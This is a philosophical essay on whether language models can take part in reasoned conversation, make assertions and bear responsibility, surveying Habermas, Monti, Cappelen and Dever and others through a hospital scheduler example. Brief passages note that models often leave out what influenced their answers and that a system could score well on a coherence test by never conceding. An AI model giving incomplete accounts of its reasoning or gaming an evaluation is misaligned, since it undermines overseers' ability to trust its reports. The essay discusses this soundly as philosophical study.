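Suppose a language model runs the scheduler, keeps its promises, admits mistakes and changes its plan when the ward manager gives it a good reason. She could describe Tuesday's conversation as an argument with the scheduler or as her own thinking, helped by a machine that produces apt sentences, and the transcript would fit both descriptions. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) traces disputes of this kind to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition, so better transcripts alone are unlikely to end them.

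### Older tests for a partner in conversation

Donald Davidson argued in 1982 that only creatures with language have beliefs. Suppose a man believes he has a coin in his pocket, then empties the pocket and finds nothing. To be surprised, he has to notice that his belief was false, so he needs the concept of a belief as something that can be false. Davidson thought that a creature gets this concept only by communicating. When two people respond to the same object and to each other, their responses sometimes differ, and this gives them the idea that the object is a certain way regardless of what either of them thinks.

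Many philosophers deny that having beliefs requires having the concept of belief. A dog that digs for a bone somebody has removed seems to have a false belief without knowing what a belief is. Language models easily meet Davidson's requirement of language, but a model that only exchanges text with the manager doesn't see the shelf she is looking at. Davidson criticised Alan Turing's imitation game on similar grounds, arguing that typed answers don't show an examiner how a machine's words connect with things in the world.

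Daniel Dennett listed six conditions of personhood in 1976: a person is rational, others attribute beliefs and desires to it, others take a certain attitude towards it, it can return that attitude, it can communicate in words, and it is conscious of itself. Even a chess program meets the first three, since people predict its moves by assuming that it wants to win. Returning the attitude is harder because it requires beliefs about other people's beliefs and desires. Dennett followed Grice in holding that a speaker communicates verbally only if he intends the hearer to recognise what he intends. He connected self-consciousness with asking oneself for reasons and changing one's desires in response, much as one might persuade somebody else.

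These are conditions for being a person, and a scheduler might take part in a conversation about deliveries without being a person. But when the manager objects that the scheduler ignores the porters' night shifts, she wants it to consider whether it should care about them, which is close to the last condition.

Habermas adds that speakers must share a lifeworld, the background of practices, relationships and common assumptions that people rely on when they talk. People grow into it as children and become responsible for what they say and do by learning to exchange reasons with others. They can also question the norms they grew up with and revise them together.

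### Monti's case against current models

Paolo Monti applies these demands to chatbots in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*. He starts from Noam Chomsky's distinction between linguistic competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, and performance, the use of it. Chatbots perform impressively, but they learn by predicting words in text, whereas children learn from conversations about things they can see and touch. Monti grants that researchers dispute whether models have competence in grammar. He thinks models fall short more clearly in using language to achieve things with other people, which also draws on abilities outside language.

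Habermas extended Chomsky's idea to communicative competence, the know-how for addressing others with claims they could accept. Monti argues that chatbots have communicative performance without full communicative competence, because each of the three validity claims depends on a relation to a world that they lack.

| Validity claim | World it refers to | What a chatbot lacks, according to Monti |
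|---|---|---|
| Truth | The objective world | Experience with which to raise and check claims of its own |
| Rightness | The social world | Relationships with other speakers as peers |
| Sincerity | The speaker's inner world | Inner states that its conduct could confirm or betray |

If the scheduler says, "I'm sorry, the ward is nearly out of saline and you should have heard from me first," Monti would conclude that it raises no claim of its own in any part of the sentence. On this view, the statement about saline comes from patterns in text, the "should" from other people's relationships, and the apology from a design that imitates human speech. The scheduler's competence is derivative because it depends on claims that the writers of its training texts once raised.

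Communicative agents must also be able to reconsider the rules they follow. Monti imagines a chatbot whose developers ban certain words. It cannot use them, contest the ban or revise it. The chatbot can correct a mistake that a user points out, but its guidelines come from developers who often keep them secret.

The exchange is therefore one-sided. The chatbot can change the manager's mind, but Monti holds that nothing comparable happens in the chatbot, even if it replies that she has convinced it. Habermas requires a real dialogue to justify a norm, and here only one party can rethink the norm. Monti expects that chatbots able to show which training sources bear on a statement would bring the exchange closer to a dialogue, because they would treat users as people owed an explanation, though he doesn't think this would give the chatbots a lifeworld.

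An earlier paper, Monti's *AI Enters Public Discourse* (2024), draws a less sharp contrast between language models and people. Habermas rejected the comparison of minds with computers because it leaves out how thinking develops among other people. But he accepted that a culture's shared store of symbols can in a sense programme individual brains, and Monti points out that language models learn from the same store. Although people and models are entirely different systems to an outside observer, Monti thinks the difference is much subtler to someone taking part in a conversation with them.

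He also draws on Habermas's worry that a daughter whose parents chose her genes could not meet them as an equal, because she could never exchange roles with them. A model stands in a similar relation to its developers. This objection to counting models as participants is weaker than it looks, because the daughter could still argue with her parents and be right.

### Whether a model can perform a speech act

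*Pragmatics beyond humans* (2025) names Reto Gubelmann among the critics who think that language models can't perform speech acts. Gubelmann imagines a tortoise whose tracks on a beach happen to spell out the solution to a walker's problem. The tortoise hasn't told the walker anything, because it had no intention of helping. A chatbot is far more likely to give good advice, but in his view it isn't talking to anyone either, because speaking is an action, and an action requires a subject who pursues a goal with it.

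Gubelmann explains the missing goals with Kant's distinction between mechanisms, which have no goals of their own, and organisms, which work to maintain themselves even when they are very simple. An "artificial speaker" might then be a contradiction, since anything with goals of its own would not be artificial in Kant's sense. But during training, parts of a model take on functions that no engineer assigned, such as linking a pronoun to what it refers to, and Gubelmann suggests that this may be a small first step towards non-biological organisms.

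The analogy understates what a chatbot does, because a chatbot's advice depends on the question, whereas the tortoise would have left the same tracks whatever the walker's problem was. Gubelmann can still insist that a speaker's goals must be its own. But self-maintenance seems an odd test of that, since trying to keep itself running would not make a scheduler any better at discussing Thursday with the manager.

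According to *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025), Gubelmann holds that models' words have meaning in Wittgenstein's sense, where meaning lies in use, because training on human feedback involves models in some norm-governed practices. The paper objects that people use models within such practices, and that taking part in them would require experience, intentionality and accountability.

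*LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can’t Perform Speech Acts* (2026) argues from causation instead. Drawing on the computer scientist Judea Pearl, it claims that language models cannot learn or understand causal relations. The paper reasons that theory of mind is a causal theory, so models lack one and cannot form the intentions about other minds that a speaker needs. It attributes their good scores on theory-of-mind tests to a different mechanism from the human one. The premise about causation looks vulnerable, because Richens and colleagues proved, for simple environments, that an agent able to reach a wide range of goals must have learned the effects of its actions.

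### The case for counting them as speakers

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) take the opposite view. Their Whole Hog Thesis is that sophisticated language models are full linguistic and cognitive agents, with understanding, beliefs, desires, knowledge and intentions. They start from everyday observations, such as ChatGPT answering questions and making suggestions, and add the plausible premises that answering implies knowing, knowing implies believing, and acting implies intending.

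Cappelen and Dever argue that a low-level description of a model, such as "a program that predicts the next word", doesn't settle what the model can do. They call dismissing models on that basis the "Just an X" fallacy. They also discuss "Games of Lacks", in which critics name something they say models lack, such as a body or a connection between words and things. In each case they argue that models have it or that cognition doesn't require it, often by pointing out how much human abilities vary. Their defence covers most mental states but, as *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) points out, is neutral on consciousness.

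Their critics can reject the starting point, because a printed timetable also gives the manager an answer and nobody thinks it knows when the van comes. They can also question the links between capacities. These links hold well enough among people, but in the Rock, Paper, Scissors experiment a model predicted its opponent's moves almost perfectly and then didn't use its predictions. So we can't safely infer that a model with a few human capacities has the rest.

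Arai and Tsugawa offer a narrower defence based on Brandom's theory of meaning, which explains content by the norms of public exchange. They prefer this theory because it lets them stay neutral about what goes on inside a model. On Grice's theory, they would first have to find out whether a model has intentions, and on John Searle's, whether it is conscious. They reject the rival theory that meaning consists in truth conditions partly because it would make models' sentences meaningless, which they find counterintuitive. This won't persuade critics who accept that models' sentences are meaningless.

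Other philosophers ask only whether a model can assert something. In *AI Assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue that a system's outputs must have the function of describing how things are, and that the agents it deals with must be able to sanction it, because assertion is a social practice with norms. A model that has only learned to predict text does not meet the first requirement. Further training for correctness may give its outputs that function, but Butlin and Viebahn think such a model still cannot be sanctioned. They therefore hold that a machine could make assertions, but do not credit the models they discuss with doing so.

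Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, find weighty considerations both for and against the view that chatbots make assertions. They propose an intermediate category, "proto-assertion", based on how children learn to assert things. The comparison suits a system that makes claims before it can fully answer for them. However, adults hold children to more and more of what they say, and a chatbot needs some equivalent of that to get beyond proto-assertion.

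### Who answers for the claim

If the scheduler gives the manager false information, she can stop trusting it. Her distrust has no effect on a scheduler that forgets her when the conversation ends. But if the scheduler remembers her and needs her cooperation, her distrust rules out plans it would otherwise have chosen, which begins to look like a sanction. Designers can therefore work toward meeting Butlin and Viebahn's unmet requirement, although some philosophers will say that a sanction has to matter to the agent that receives it.

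Early legal rulings have held the organisation that uses the chatbot responsible. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) reports that a German appeal court in Hamm held a medical practice liable for misrepresentations by its website chatbot and rejected the defence that the chatbot was a third party. A Canadian tribunal reached a similar result in 2024. Such rulings don't settle whether a chatbot makes assertions, because employers are often liable for what their employees say to customers even though the employees are making assertions themselves.

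One could treat the scheduler as a proxy through which the hospital speaks, as Butlin and Viebahn suggest for some uses of AI. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that this doesn't always work. Suppose the scheduler promises the manager a Wednesday delivery and nobody at the hospital knows. She seems to have a claim on someone, but it is hard to identify who owes her the van. The paper finds that the chatbot itself seems to be the best candidate for responsibility. Then either chatbots don't really speak, in which case people are badly mistaken about what they produce, or we need a broader notion of responsibility.

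### Unequal partners

*Asymmetric Communication* accepts that people and models communicate but places all responsibility with the people. Its author, Enzo Fenoglio, combines Wittgenstein's language games, activities in which utterances count as moves under shared rules, with Niklas Luhmann's view that the receiver completes a communication by understanding it. When the manager reads "the delivery can wait", she makes it a move in the conversation. Three conditions define the asymmetry:

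- Only the person receiving an output enforces standards of correctness.
- Only people bear commitments and accountability.
- An output has no standing until somebody takes it up, even if only to reject it.

These conditions are meant to hold however capable the model becomes. In Fenoglio's account, undertaking a commitment means occupying a position in which others can challenge and sanction you, and you bear the consequences of losing your entitlement. He accepts that some models have a limited ability to report their internal states, as Lindsey's experiments suggest, but says that neither such reports nor any other behavioural evidence could put a model in that position.

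The account explains why an excellent transcript doesn't settle whether a model is a participant. But if being a participant depends on holding a certain position, people could in principle create that position for an artificial system. A hospital might let wards formally challenge the scheduler, and withdraw the scheduler's right to fix deliveries if it repeatedly makes false claims. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could make an artificial system a participant in this way. It is therefore hard to see why the asymmetry in such exchanges should be permanent.

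Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, also separate conversation from agency, describing ChatGPT as an interlocutor without autonomous agency, a "library-that-talks". It carries out tasks whose structure reflects a purpose that isn't its own. They think a person working closely with a model can still produce a form of agency closer to intentional action than the use of any earlier tool.

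Leighton (2026), in *Do LLMs Speak?*, argues that the answer depends on which theory of meaning one accepts. Followers of Grice require a speaker's intentions. Other theories require the right causal links to the world, or functions that evolution selected. Leighton treats these requirements as additions to a core that nearly everyone accepts, in which utterances support inferences, coordinate people and change under correction. If a user asks what Paris is known for and then explains that she meant Paris, Texas, a chatbot can revise its answer accordingly. Requiring Grice's intentions for language would also exclude a two-year-old who points at a biscuit and says "want".

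Leighton concludes that models are sensitive to norms but not responsible for following them. A responsible speaker recognises a claim as her own commitment, admits when it conflicts with the evidence, understands her reasons as a defence of it and bears the consequences. A model may apologise for naming Sydney as Australia's capital, then make the same mistake in the next conversation.

Leighton argues that written reasoning and long-term memory don't make a language model a participant, because it can retrieve an earlier statement without treating it as binding. It would have to identify its past reasoning as its own, let that reasoning constrain what it does later, and resolve any conflict by defending, revising or withdrawing a claim. He says better training won't close the gap, but he also says his analysis concerns current designs. The distinction between sensitivity and responsibility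 may well be conceptual, but whether a given system is responsible or merely sensitive depends partly on how it works. A scheduler that checks every plan against a record of its promises already does some of what he asks. He would object that the record only influences its outputs, but people also rely on diaries and contracts to keep their word.

Lakel (2025), in *From LLM to LDM*, sets aside whether models understand and asks what they do. He proposes four cumulative criteria for an "artificial discursive agent":

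| Criterion | What an evaluator would look for |
|---|---|
| Discursive generalisation | Arguments and styles that fit new subjects, not just those in the training texts |
| Attributable rational coherence | A position that expert judges, unaware of its source, find coherent and stable when challenged |
| Normative alignment | Conduct that fits the written norms of the community using the system |
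| Traceable biography | A record of how the system changed from version to version |

The biography usefully adds to the philosophers' conditions. If the scheduler's developer replaces its model overnight, the manager needs to know whether Monday's promises still count. The other criteria are less suited to an exchange of reasons. Stability under challenge is good only when the challenge is weak, and a system could score well by never conceding. The alignment criterion rewards a system for complying with a community's norms, whereas Monti complains that models cannot dispute them. Lakel leaves the detailed measurements to later work, so nobody can yet say how present models would score.

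### Which of Monti's premises could change

Monti's conclusion concerns current systems, so it matters which of his premises a better system could overturn.

His premise about truth is that a chatbot can't check its claims directly against the world. But a model connected to a camera in the storeroom can look at the shelf when the manager says it is bare, and withdraw its own claim if she is right. This also counts against Lakel's statement that such agents work only on documents, unless a camera image counts as a document. The camera would also partly meet Davidson's demand, since the manager and the scheduler would be responding to the same shelf and correcting each other. Monti could reply that the scheduler still doesn't live on the ward. A camera wouldn't change that, but the objection would then concern the scheduler's lack of a life there rather than its lack of access to the world.

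Monti also says, citing work from 2023, that models cannot reason about mutual mental states. This can be tested, and newer models do well on some such tests, including the calendar task of Yin and colleagues. His remark that models' values are erratic can also be tested, but the results vary. Some of the models that Chawla and colleagues studied needed several rankings to explain their choices, and others needed only one.

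The banned-words example contains more than one claim. A model that cannot use a word may still be able to argue against the ban. Whether it can change the ban depends on what its developers permit. Many employees cannot change the rules they work under, but they can still argue about them.

Researchers need to test whether a model's objection to a rule depends on the reasons given for it. A tester could forbid the scheduler to mention shortages, giving a good justification in one version and a poor one in another, and see whether it objects only when the justification is poor. Without offering a new reason, she could then press it to defend the poorly justified rule. If it changed sides, she would have grounds to doubt that its objection expressed a position it held.

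Sincerity involves claims about both conduct and experience. Monti says that a speaker shows she is sincere by acting consistently with the states she professes, and researchers can look for such consistency in models. Some of the evidence so far is unfavourable, since models often leave out what influenced their answers. But Monti also says that models have no subjective states, and someone convinced of this could dismiss any amount of consistent conduct as imitation.

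Whether the premise about rightness holds depends on other people. The scheduler cannot become the manager's peer by performing well, though a good record might persuade the hospital to let it object to a decision and expect an answer.

| Premise | What would count against it | Could behaviour falsify it? |
|---|---|---|
| It cannot check facts | Correcting its claims by looking | Yes |
| It cannot reason about what others think | Success in unfamiliar situations | Yes |
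| Its values are erratic | The same position across wordings and conversations | Yes |
| It cannot contest its rules | Objections that depend on the reasons for a rule | Yes, but changing the rule also takes permission |
| It is not a peer | People giving it that standing | No |
| It has no inner experience | No agreed evidence | No |

Monti's argument from the lack of experience is strongest for sincerity about feelings and for equal standing, and weaker for disputes about facts and plans. If the scheduler says it feels bad about a missed delivery, the manager may reasonably care whether it feels anything. But she doesn't need to know that to judge a reason such as the count being out of date, and the scheduler can act on her reply.

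### A machine that mediates

A system can also help people exchange reasons without being a party to the exchange. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an experiment in *Science* that tested a mediator called the Habermas Machine. Small groups of people in the United Kingdom considered a divisive political question, and each person wrote an opinion. A language model drafted many statements that the group might share. Another model predicted how each person would rank the statements, and a voting rule combined the predicted rankings to select one. Participants then criticised the leading statement, the system revised it, and they voted again.

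Across the experiments, which had 5,734 participants, people preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. They also rated the machine's statements as clearer, more informative and less biased. Groups were often closer to agreement afterwards. The successful statements incorporated dissenting views while respecting the majority's position. The same pattern appeared in a virtual citizens' assembly selected to represent the British population.

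On the ward, the manager, a porter and a pharmacist could each write down what they think about Thursday deliveries. The machine might draft a rule that suits the manager and the pharmacist, then revise it after the porter objects that it adds to his night shifts. The porter's objection is a claim he can defend, but nobody can ask the machine to justify its position on Thursday deliveries, because it has none.

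Habermas would have reservations about the Habermas Machine. It selects statements by how much it predicts people will like them, much as the reward model in the persuasion experiments selected replies by how much they would persuade a listener. A statement can be popular because it is vague or because everybody in the group has made the same mistake, and the machine doesn't check facts. The participants also wrote to the machine instead of answering one another, so the porter never got to ask the manager why his nights counted for less than her stock. But unlike the listeners in the persuasion experiments, the participants supplied the opinions themselves and could reject the statements the machine produced from them.
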